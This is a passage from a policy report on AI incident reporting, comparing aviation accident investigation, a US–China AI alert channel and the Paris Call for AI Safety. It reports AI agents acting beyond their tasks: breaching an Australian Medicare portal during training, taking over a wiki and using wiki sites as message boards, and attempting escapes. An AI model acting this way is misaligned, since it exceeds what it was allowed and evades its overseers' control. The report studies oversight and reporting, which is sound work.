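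They want the guidelines to recognise harm that arises when systems interact or that builds up over many events. The OECD's definition already covers both, since it includes "one or more AI systems" and a "series of events", so the Commission would not need new wording. They also want confidential channels through which users, researchers and employees can report, because outsiders may see a pattern that no single provider can.

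Someone would still have to connect the reports. Each company could describe its own system, and the first authority to suspect a link could issue a shared reference number, adapting the method banks use under FIRE. The companies could then file without admitting they caused the harm. This would work for fuel prices, where regulators already know who runs the software, but less well for agents that hide their origin.

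### Incidents that nobody reports

Kwon agreed at the Australian hearing that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. No one at Services Australia had acted on any alarm set off by the agent. Evidence also becomes harder to find over time. The security executive in TechRadar notes that many organisations keep security logs for about 90 days, and OpenAI wrote to Australia on day 84. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. By then, a victim with ordinary logging might have had no logs of the breach left to examine.

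Victims also sometimes want incidents kept quiet. On 18 September, two days after OpenAI had published reports on six other cases, a member of the minister's staff asked whether the company would also go public about the Medicare breach. Services Australia's head of information security later wrote that he would seek an agreement that the company would publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. His caution was reasonable, since his team was still checking the systems. But if both sides must agree to publish, either can keep a case out of the news and so out of the OECD's monitor.

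Press reports filled some of the gaps. After Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site, OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after they happened.

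Australia intends to make reporting compulsory. On 10 November it accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare case and announced a regulator that could penalise companies that fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cyber incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the duty would also cover misaligned behavior, making it broader than California's. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome a reporting law. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027 and has not decided how many days companies will have to report.

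Companies that report on time may get some protection from penalties. Without it, a company's lawyers have a strong reason to investigate for as long as the law allows before they admit anything. Critics will object that protection lets a careless developer escape punishment by reporting promptly. A compromise would bar prosecutors from using the report as evidence but leave the company liable for what its agent did. The protection should lapse if the company withheld facts it knew.

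Near misses need different treatment because there are so many of them. OpenAI's review of past activity covered billions of training and test runs, and reports of blocked attempts from even a tiny share of them would overwhelm a government office. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a near-miss record for consequential cases only. The record would state the agent's task and tools, what it did beyond the task, the evidence, how staff detected and stopped it, any effects on outsiders and the conditions for restarting. It would also separate what the agent did from researchers' guesses about why, since an agent's own explanation of its conduct is weak evidence. Aviation has long used confidential reports of this kind.

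Developers could report less serious cases as totals, along with the total number of runs. A figure such as 40 blocked escape attempts in two million runs would give governments a rate, which they cannot get from news reports. Companies would define a blocked attempt differently at first. The testing institutes had the same problem with test scores, and they are well placed to work out a common definition.

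Cost is a more serious obstacle for small developers. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of records, using some 7,000 chips. A university laboratory could not do this, but it could keep good logs from the start and fill in a short template. A regulator could also set a lower standard for developers whose agents have no internet access.

Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* proposes that national AI institutes, including China's, commit to exchanging incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm crosses a border. Its example is the chatbot Grok, which from December 2025 generated thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people who had not consented. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, and Britain, France, India and others each opened or widened their own proceedings.

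Grok is a weak example for a reporting rule, because the images were public and governments knew about them within days. Governments lacked a common response, and exchanging data would not have given them one. The Medicare breach is a better example, but it also shows the limits of a rule between institutes. Australia's institute learned of the breach nine days after Services Australia received the email, so it could not have shared anything about it before 19 September. A 48-hour rule would have helped Australia only if OpenAI had told the American institute in August, and no law required OpenAI to do so.

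## Aviation accident investigation

When an airliner crashes abroad, the country where it came down must investigate, notify the countries that registered and built the aircraft, and let them send experts. After the Medicare breach, by contrast, the US government had no duty to warn Australia, and Australia had no right to examine OpenAI's logs. The aviation rules rest on a treaty, but governments have since worked out nearly all the details without renegotiating it.

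### A short article and a long annex

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that now has 193 member states. The convention's article on accident inquiries is two sentences long (*Convention on International Civil Aviation*, 1944, PacLII). Under it, a country where a foreign aircraft has a fatal accident must hold an inquiry. The country that registered the aircraft may send observers and must receive the findings.

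The rest is in technical annexes, which ICAO's 36-state Council adopts by a two-thirds vote. Member states undertake to follow the standards in the annexes and to try to follow the recommended practices. The Council adopted the annex on accident investigation in 1951. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) includes the nineteenth amendment, which extends the rules to certified drones from 26 November 2026. National parliaments do not have to ratify amendments to the annex.

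A state can depart from a standard if it notifies ICAO of the difference, and it has 60 days to do so after the ICAO Council adopts an amendment. The Council of the European Union (2026), for example, decided to support a new amendment on conflicts of interest but planned to notify ICAO where EU law differs from it. However, the ICAO Council specified in 1951 that no state may opt out of holding the inquiry, admitting observers from the country of registration or sending that country the findings.

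### Grading governments

States do not always report how their practices differ from ICAO standards, so ICAO has audited them since 1999. Auditors score how fully a government has put into effect eight elements of safety oversight. Anyone can compare a country's scores with the global average in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*.

New Zealand scored 70.05% in its 2025 ICAO audit, lower than in its previous audit. Its own regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (2026), published the result and reported that ICAO found no significant safety issues. Logistafrica's *Nigeria* reports that Nigeria's score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026. The scores rate government oversight, so they don't show that Nigerian airlines are safer than New Zealand's. The Nigerian visit was also a follow-up to check whether the government had fixed known problems, so a higher score was likely.

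Other governments can restrict a country's airlines if its safety oversight is weak, although ICAO itself cannot fine a government with a low score. Under the Chicago Convention, an airline needs a country's permission to run scheduled flights there, and a country does not have to accept another's safety certificates if the requirements behind them fall below ICAO's minimum standards. The United States and the EU make their own assessments and restrict airlines from countries whose oversight they consider too weak.

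### From the crash to the final report

If a Brazilian-built airliner registered and operated in Kenya crashes in Portugal with Indian passengers on board, Annex 13 gives each of the four countries a different role.

| Country | Connection | Rights in the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | The crash happened there | Leads the inquiry, or hands all or part of it to another country |
| Kenya | Registered the aircraft; home of the airline | Sends a representative, with advisers from the airline, who sees all relevant evidence and joins discussions of the causes |
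| Brazil | Designed and built the aircraft | The same, with advisers from the manufacturer |
| India | Lost citizens | Sends an expert who may visit the site, see facts approved for release and receive the final report |

The inquiry then goes through six steps:

1. *Notification.* Portugal tells Kenya, Brazil and ICAO as quickly as it can. It must not wait until its information is complete.
2. *Evidence.* Portugal's investigators, who must be independent of its aviation regulator, take control of the wreckage and the flight recorders.
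3. *Preliminary report.* Within 30 days Portugal sends the early findings to ICAO and the other countries involved. It may keep this report confidential, although Annex 13 recommends publishing one after accidents that attract wide attention.
4. *Consultation.* Kenya and Brazil have 30 days to comment on the draft final report, or 60 if they ask for more time. If Portugal does not revise the draft to reflect a comment, the country that made it can have it attached.
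5. *Final report.* Portugal publishes the report within a year if possible. If it cannot, it must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the crash.
6. *Recommendations.* A country that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to explain what it will do, or why it will do nothing.

Under the rule against waiting for complete information, the reason OpenAI gave for its delay in telling Australia would not have been acceptable. Another rule covers events that the country where they happened has not noticed. If an aircraft nearly crashed in Portugal without the Portuguese authorities knowing, Kenya would have to tell them. Annex 13 calls a near-crash like this a "serious incident", meaning an event with a high probability of an accident. It differs from an accident only in the result. For all but the lightest aircraft, the country where it happened must investigate a serious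 incident as well as an accident.

Governments often miss the deadline for the final report. CAPA's *ICAO updates accident investigation framework to address conflicts of interest* reports a complaint by the airline trade association IATA that only 48% of accidents since 2018 had a published final report. Some of those accidents may have been too recent for a report to be due, so the figure may overstate the problem. The law firm DAC Beachcroft finds that cases involving conflict zones, suspected attacks or defence secrets account for a disproportionate share of the investigations that never produce a full public report.

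### Prevention without blame

Under Annex 13 the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents. Courts can still convict people or award damages, but in separate proceedings. Investigators must not release certain records for other purposes. These records include cockpit voice recordings, witness statements, medical information and the investigators' own draft report. An authority chosen by the government can make an exception if the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations, but the public should never hear the cockpit audio.

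A mechanic who expects a statement to end up in court has good reason to say as little as possible. Victims' families may see keeping such statements secret as protection for the guilty, and Annex 13 only partly addresses this concern. Prosecutors can gather their own evidence, but they may struggle to obtain the most revealing testimony.

In an AI investigation, this argument would justify protecting what engineers tell investigators but not the record of what an agent did, because protecting that record would not affect anyone's willingness to speak.

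### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. United Airlines had earlier reported an incident that foreshadowed the crash, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, said it had not known what to do with the information, according to AOPA, a pilots' association. Since 1976 the Aviation Safety Reporting System has let pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report such events in confidence.

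The FAA pays for the system and NASA, the American space and aeronautics agency, runs it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA asked for a third party because it recognised that its power to punish people would discourage them from reporting. NASA has no such power and removes identifying details before it shares a report. In 2012 the programme's director said it had never broken a reporter's confidentiality in a million reports, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2012).

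Reporters also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns from another source that a pilot broke a rule, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. According to a NASA presentation (2021), the conditions include reporting the event to NASA within ten days and having committed no other violation in the previous five years. The policy excludes deliberate violations, crimes, accidents and cases that show a lack of competence.

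NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month at first and 106,087 in all of 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA issued 243 alerts that year (AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*), or one for every 437 reports. The reports also led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight. In 2018, about 42% of reports did not involve a broken rule, so immunity is not the only reason people file them.

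People choose whether to report, so the number of reports does not measure how often something happens. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating the reports as a statistical sample.

An AI version of aviation's incident reporting programme would need protections that bind employers. A pilot can lose a licence, but an AI engineer has none and mainly risks being fired or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. The programme would also need a host that cannot punish developers, such as NIST's AI testing centre. Under the October 2026 guidance, developers also report to the National Security Agency, which foreign engineers might trust less.

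### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied responsibility for three days and then admitted it. Because the crash happened in Iran, Annex 13 put Iran in charge of the inquiry.

The investigators belonged to Iran's civil aviation regulator, which had no authority over the Revolutionary Guards. Annex 13 requires flight recorders to be read "without delay", but Iran did not have them read until July, in Paris. Iran's final report, in March 2021, blamed an air defence crew that had mistaken the airliner for a threat. Canada's transport safety board objected that the report did not explain why the missiles had been launched or why the airspace had stayed open. Canada had lost 55 citizens, which gave it only the limited rights that India has in the example above.

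Under Annex 13, foreign experts were still present when technicians read the recorders, and Iran published a report confirming the missile strikes. But the inquiry could not establish what had gone wrong inside the military, because the government leading it controlled that evidence.

The outcome was different when a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014. Ukraine handed the inquiry to the Netherlands, which had lost more citizens than any other country. The Dutch investigators identified the type of missile and also criticised Ukraine for leaving its airspace open. Annex 13 also allowed Iran to hand over its inquiry, but did not require it to.

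On 27 March 2026 ICAO's Council adopted the amendment on conflicts of interest, which applies from November 2028. According to ICAO, it encourages a government in Iran's position to delegate the inquiry or invite ICAO and other countries to observe. Both steps remain optional. The amendment also makes clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to evidence. ICAO does not normally join an investigation unless the responsible government asks, as Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains.

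The countries that lost citizens have had to pursue Iran's responsibility separately. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain brought a case to the ICAO Council in January 2024, alleging that Iran had broken the Chicago Convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The Council accepted jurisdiction in March 2025 (UK Government, *PS752*, 2025), and Iran appealed that decision to the ICJ (*Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84*, 2025). The four countries filed their reply on 27 March 2026 (Global Affairs Canada, 2026), so the Council's jurisdiction was still in dispute more than six years after the crash.

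### Aircraft outside the rules

The Chicago Convention does not apply to state aircraft, those in military, customs or police service, so Annex 13 gives nobody a right to join the inquiry if an air force transport plane crashes abroad. Governments probably would not have accepted the convention without this exclusion. The nuclear notification duty has a similar gap for weapons accidents.

The exclusion of state aircraft depends on an aircraft's use rather than its design. The same Boeing is civil when an airline flies it and a state aircraft when an air force does. AI rules could copy this test, since one model can serve both a bank and a defence ministry. The test would be harder to apply to a model that is still in training and has no users, like the one that got into the Medicare portal. PS752 also shows that militaries can be involved in civilian accidents even when the rules exclude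 them.

### How far the comparison holds

A crash is hard to hide and leaves wreckage in the country that investigates it, whereas an AI failure can stay inside one company. Even when an AI failure harms someone abroad, most of the evidence stays on the developer's servers. If Australia had led an inquiry into the Medicare breach, it could have examined its own server but not the agent's instructions or reasoning. Annex 13 requires other governments to share relevant information on request. An AI version would also need a law in the developer's country requiring the company to preserve its logs and hand them over.

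The other big difference is that a country can deny an airline landing rights, but a model on foreign servers can reach that country's users or attack its networks without permission. The EU's market power is a partial substitute, but it may not apply to an agent that escapes during testing, before it is on any market.

Most of the procedures do not depend on either condition. Governments could copy several of them through national law or informal agreements:

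- The testing institutes in NAAIMES could each publish where their methods differ from the network's guidance, as states do with ICAO standards.
- Australia could include a 30-day factual report and a 90-day deadline for answering recommendations in the incident law it plans for 2027.
- Any country could protect engineers' statements to investigators and set up a confidential reporting programme. The United States needed no treaty for NASA's, and Britain has run a similar one since 1982.

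Audits would have to wait, because most governments do not yet supervise AI developers closely enough for an auditor to grade.

Access to foreign evidence is the hardest part of the aviation system to copy, but two governments could agree on it between themselves. If an AI agent from one country got into a network in the other, the second country's investigators could see the relevant logs and attend interviews, provided they published nothing without consent. Representatives in aviation inquiries already accept that condition. The United States and Australia share far more sensitive intelligence than this, so they are a plausible first pair.

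## The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China trust each other much less than the United States and Australia do, but in September 2026 they agreed to set up a direct line for warning each other about AI incidents. By early December neither government appeared to have said publicly that the line was working or who would answer it.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. No second round followed before President Biden left office. But in November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

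Trump and Xi discussed a new AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. On 20 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who leads the trade talks, in New York. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the talks left out American controls on chip exports and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

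Six days later, after Trump and Xi had met in Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a further AI dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The commitments appear in two separate summaries of the summit, and there is no signed text.

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that the two countries were building the channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports. China is outside the network of government testing institutes (NAAIMES), so this exchange would give its officials a rare chance to discuss test methods with American officials. On 12 November a China Daily editorial,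 republished by Sina, welcomed the dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting high-tech exports to China.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that AI systems make. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Trump told reporters that he and Xi would introduce "joint guardrails".

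### Two accounts of the same agreement

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence"; the leaders agreed to use the term | "Artificial intelligence" |
| Incident channel | A bilateral communication channel | The same |
| Next exchange | A high-level exchange by November | An AI dialogue in November |
| Military use, after Shenzhen | Humans involved in any military decision; no autonomy in major military actions | AI should stay under human control; no specific military limits |

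The dispute over the name would matter if the two governments wrote a definition of an incident. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, but an ordinary reader would not call a trading program or a face-recognition system a super intelligence. A Chinese official could therefore argue that a failure in one fell outside an agreement on "SI incidents". The two sides could avoid this by describing the kinds of event they want reported and letting each translation use its own name for the technology.

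The accounts of the Shenzhen talks differ in substance. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentions preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contained the military understanding. Bessent's statements are therefore the only public evidence of it, and he phrased it in two ways. His requirement of human involvement in "any" military decision would cover a ship's defences firing automatically at an incoming missile, but his ban on autonomy in "major military actions" probably would not.

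It is also unclear how much involvement would be enough. A commander could approve an entire operation or confirm each strike, and both would count as involvement. The 2024 pledge by Biden and Xi covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that decision is easy to identify, and the White House put the pledge in writing. The Shenzhen understanding is much broader but much less specific about what either military has to do.

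### Did the November exchange take place?

According to the business news outlet Yicai, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said on 24 September that the two countries had already held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations. But on 8 October, when a journalist asked when the new dialogue would first meet, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokeswoman referred the question to the responsible authorities, the financial news service Wallstreetcn reported. Trade officials seem to control the dialogue on the Chinese side, and Bessent's role suggests the same is true in Washington. Officials on both sides know each other well from the tariff talks, but they don't run computer networks, military command centres or AI laboratories.

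On 21 November Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the next AI dialogue for the 27th. There appears to be no public report that the meeting took place or was postponed. The Shenzhen summit might satisfy the American wording, since the two presidents discussed AI there on 19 November and that is a high-level exchange. It does not seem to have replaced the dialogue, because on 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next round as due that month.

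Both governments published accounts of other meetings that month, including military talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. The two countries' new trade council also held its first talks on agriculture, which China's ministry described as candid and constructive (UA.News' *China and US hold first agricultural trade talks*). They could have easily publicised an AI meeting on the 27th too, though officials may have met quietly. On 3 December a senior Chinese diplomat in Washington, Qiu Wenxing, said the two countries should coordinate more on AI safety, and United Daily News' account of his speech mentions no recent AI talks.

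Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. They could use the meeting to name the offices that will run the channel.

### What would count as an incident

Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, told the AFP news agency that the important questions were how the text defined an incident and who sat at each end. He asked whether an incident would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. The answer for each might be different:

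- *A stolen model.* The victim would be reporting a crime, possibly to the government it suspects. The United States would be unlikely to use the channel for this except to make an accusation.
- *An intrusion that used AI.* If criminals directed the AI, existing contacts between police or cybersecurity agencies could handle it. If agents acted without instructions, as in the Medicare breach, the developer's government would have information that the victim needed.
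- *A market crash.* Financial regulators already have ways to reach one another, and they might not know for days whether AI had contributed.

The best type of incident to define first is an agent acting without instructions, because a mistaken belief about who ordered an intrusion could start a crisis. The American guidance of October 2026 calls this a control incident, a term China has not adopted. The two governments could agree to report only control incidents that reach a network in the other country. They would have to decide whether to include blocked attempts.

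The channel also needs a procedure for responding to alerts. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A Chinese official who received an alert at night would need to know whom to wake, whether to reply, and whether the American developer had already shut the agents down. Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests fixed contact points, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures.

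### What earlier lines had

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In 1963 the two governments set up a hotline, which carried written messages so that each side could translate carefully before replying. Operators tested it every hour. In June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. Moscow backed Egypt and Syria in the war, and might otherwise have seen the planes on radar and assumed they were joining the fighting.

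Leaders could decide for themselves when to send a message over the hotline, but a 1971 agreement to reduce the risk of nuclear war made some messages mandatory. Each side had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. It also had to report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or interference with those systems, if they could create such a risk. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either side could ask the other for information.

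In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals, staffed around the clock. The centres mostly exchange routine notices, such as advance warnings of missile launches. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would still give notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, which is much narrower and clearly benefits both sides.

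| Line | What triggers a message | Who handles it | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | A leader decides to send one | Permanent operators | Hourly tests |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Listed nuclear incidents and warning-system alarms | Hotline operators, in urgent cases | None required |
| Risk reduction centres, 1987 | Mostly notices that other agreements require | Duty officers in both capitals | Regular notices |
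| US–China maritime talks, 1998 | None; officers discuss past encounters | Both militaries | Meetings |
| AI channel, 2026 | "AI incidents", with no public definition | Unknown | None known |

The phone lines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said in 2021 that calls on the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

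The 1998 maritime agreement brings officers from both countries together to discuss close encounters between ships and aircraft. Beijing suspended the meetings in August 2022 to show its displeasure at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, when the risk of an accident around the island was higher than usual. They resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. China could also suspend an AI channel to show displeasure, even when the risk of an incident is high.

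The two countries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) cites a report that disagreements among US administration officials have slowed progress. Delay in the AI work would be unsurprising, since the AI channel lacks the regular working groups and decades of earlier talks behind the military memorandum.

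### Neither government has the facts

In 1967 President Johnson knew what US military aircraft were doing because he commanded them, but an American official warning Beijing about an AI agent would depend on what a private company had noticed and chosen to report.

*Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a commentary by Lee and Hedlin that appeared in Spanish, mainly argues that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Bills that would do so have stalled in Congress, and some states have reporting laws that cover only part of the problem. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no deadline and does not require them to notify a regulator. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is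 designing ways to report AI incidents to the government but cannot impose them.

The US government also has limited means of checking what companies tell it. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of CAISI, its AI testing centre, at $15 million, against almost $90 million for the British counterpart. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one.

In China the problem is expertise within the agencies that supervise AI. The government has broad power over technology companies, and its internet regulator has recently required security testing and protection against loss of control. But several ministries and agencies share the supervision of AI, and some lack technical staff. Many of the best specialists work at research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or internal logs. Lee and Hedlin want China to consider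 a review like the one the Super Intelligence Force is carrying out, and the United States to make testing and outside audits compulsory.

The Medicare breach supports this argument. If the portal had been in Shanghai, even a perfectly staffed hotline would have carried no warning for at least the first 55 days, because nobody in the US government or at OpenAI knew what had happened.

But the two countries have different reporting gaps, which could help. China requires the victim to report, so if an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital and the hospital noticed, Beijing would probably know before Washington. The first useful message might then be a question from Beijing. Washington could pass the time of the intrusion and the internet addresses involved to the few companies able to run such agents, and ask each to search its logs. Lee and Hedlin are right that a warning from the developer's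 side needs better reporting laws, but the two governments could start using a channel to answer questions before those laws exist.

### The case for a thin channel

Suppose agents from an American training run get into the control system of a Chinese port while the Chinese navy is exercising near Taiwan. Port staff see rapid commands from American addresses and can't tell whether a company has lost control of its software or the US military is preparing an attack. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it was unclear how either government could reassure the other in such a case.

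With a working channel, an American duty officer could tell Beijing which company's run it was, when it had started, what task the agents had, and that the company was shutting it down. Beijing could then check whether the intrusion stopped at the stated time. If it did, that would show only that the Americans could stop the agents, not that the intrusion had begun by accident, since an intelligence agency could also end an operation on request. The description of the task would be better evidence. The agent in the Medicare breach was looking for statistics on skin medicines, and an investigator could compare that explanation with the files it had opened.

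Sun argues that a channel does not require the two countries to trust each other first, only to recognise that both are vulnerable. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, also thinks a notification system is readily achievable. He doubts that it would slow the competition, and notes that the plan gives companies no role.

### Silence and deception

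A government that knows its country's AI agents have broken into a rival's network might prefer to say nothing, especially if the rival has not noticed. A warning could look like a confession, lead to demands for compensation, and embarrass a company the government wants to protect. OpenAI took weeks to tell a close US ally about a breach with minor consequences, so a faster warning to China seems unlikely without a rule that requires one.

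A state could also use the channel to lie, blaming a runaway AI agent for an intrusion it had planned. The victim might then hold back its response while the attack continued. A message should therefore never oblige the recipient to delay disconnecting its systems or removing the intruder.

Honest mistakes may be a bigger problem than lies, because they are more common. If Washington passed on an error like the one OpenAI made early on about credentials in the Medicare breach, Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect deception. Each message should separate what investigators have confirmed from what the company believes, and the sender should correct it as investigators learn more.

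American officials would also be suspicious of a message from Beijing. In September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models in "malicious campaigns", probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. On 20 November, the day he praised the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent said attacks using AI came from Chinese models and called those models dangerous. A Chinese official who reported a runaway agent that week would have given him evidence for this claim.

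These objections apply mostly to voluntary warnings. The case for using the channel to ask questions is much stronger, because the victim of an intrusion already knows about it and loses little by asking. The two governments could adopt the 1971 agreement's provision for requesting information and add a duty to acknowledge each question within an hour, even if a full answer took days. Weekly test messages would show whether the channel was staffed.

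## The Paris Call and the proposal for a permanent incident body

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting on AI safety at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026. About 50 people took part, many by video, including the leaders of eight other countries, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Scott Bessent, who described the US–China channel to an audience in New York the next day. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a non-binding declaration that governments and companies signed. The signatories left open whether the world needs a new body to deal with AI incidents. About 400 scientists had asked for one in an open letter four weeks earlier.

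### Who signed and who did not

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, lists six countries and ten companies, and early news reports gave the same numbers. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch government's version of 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Its full list is:

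- *Governments:* Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- *Companies:* Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

A Japanese company, Sakana AI, is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one. The Canadian list also names four civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

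The United States did not sign, although Bessent attended the meeting. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), China, Google and Meta also did not sign. Of the six companies that signed the White House accord in September, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Paris, so xAI and Nvidia did not sign either. No Chinese developer signed.

Six of the ten members of NAAIMES, the network of government testing institutes, also did not sign: Australia, the EU, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Australia's absence is surprising, because the Medicare breach had given it a strong reason to want faster warnings. The EU had no official representative at the meeting, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, though three of its member states signed.

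### Commit, recognise, explore

The Call creates no legal duties, but its choice of verbs still matters. Others can point out that a signatory has broken a commitment, but a signatory that only recognises the value of something has not promised to do anything.

| Verb | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Developers | Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks; be able to shut models down, including during training and internal use |
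| Commit | Governments | Offer whistleblowers confidential channels, without fear of retaliation |
| Commit | Everyone | Set up a common framework for evaluation and risk management; share information and build early warning systems |
| Agree | Everyone | Publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format; create a public repository |
| Recognise | Governments | The need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders |
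| Recognise | Everyone | The value of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing timely information about serious ones |
| Recognise the value of exploring | Everyone | Whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what it would cover |

The shutdown commitment is the most concrete. It covers models in training, which the EU's AI Act mostly does not cover. The agents that got into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face were both in training or testing. The commitment applies only to models within the developer's control, so it excludes downloaded copies of open-weight models and stolen copies of any model.

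Developers also commit to supporting testing by independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. A company that already lets one government institute test its models before release could keep this promise without changing its practices.

The signatories commit to the general aim of early warning but only recognise the value of the details. If OpenAI discovered another Medicare breach, the Call would not settle which government the company should warn or how soon. The Call does not define "AI control incidents", a term it shares with the American guidance of October 2026. It also mentions early signs of serious harm, which might cover some of the near misses that most reporting laws leave out.

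The declaration's wording is weakest on a new international mechanism. The signatories only see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so they could decide that it would not help and still have done everything they promised. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), a Spanish-language report of the French presidency's communiqué, describes a firmer commitment to study the creation of a specific mechanism.

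The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version omits the word. The commitments that follow rely on national authorities and outside evaluators to check developers, and no government would check another.

### One text for governments and companies

According to ABC Color, the French presidency describes the Call as the first declaration to bring together company commitments and an international response to the risks of advanced models. This is partly true. At the 2024 Seoul AI summit, governments signed a declaration and companies signed separate safety commitments. The G7's Hiroshima process also kept the governments' code separate from the companies' responses to it. The White House accord included both companies and a government, but only one government.

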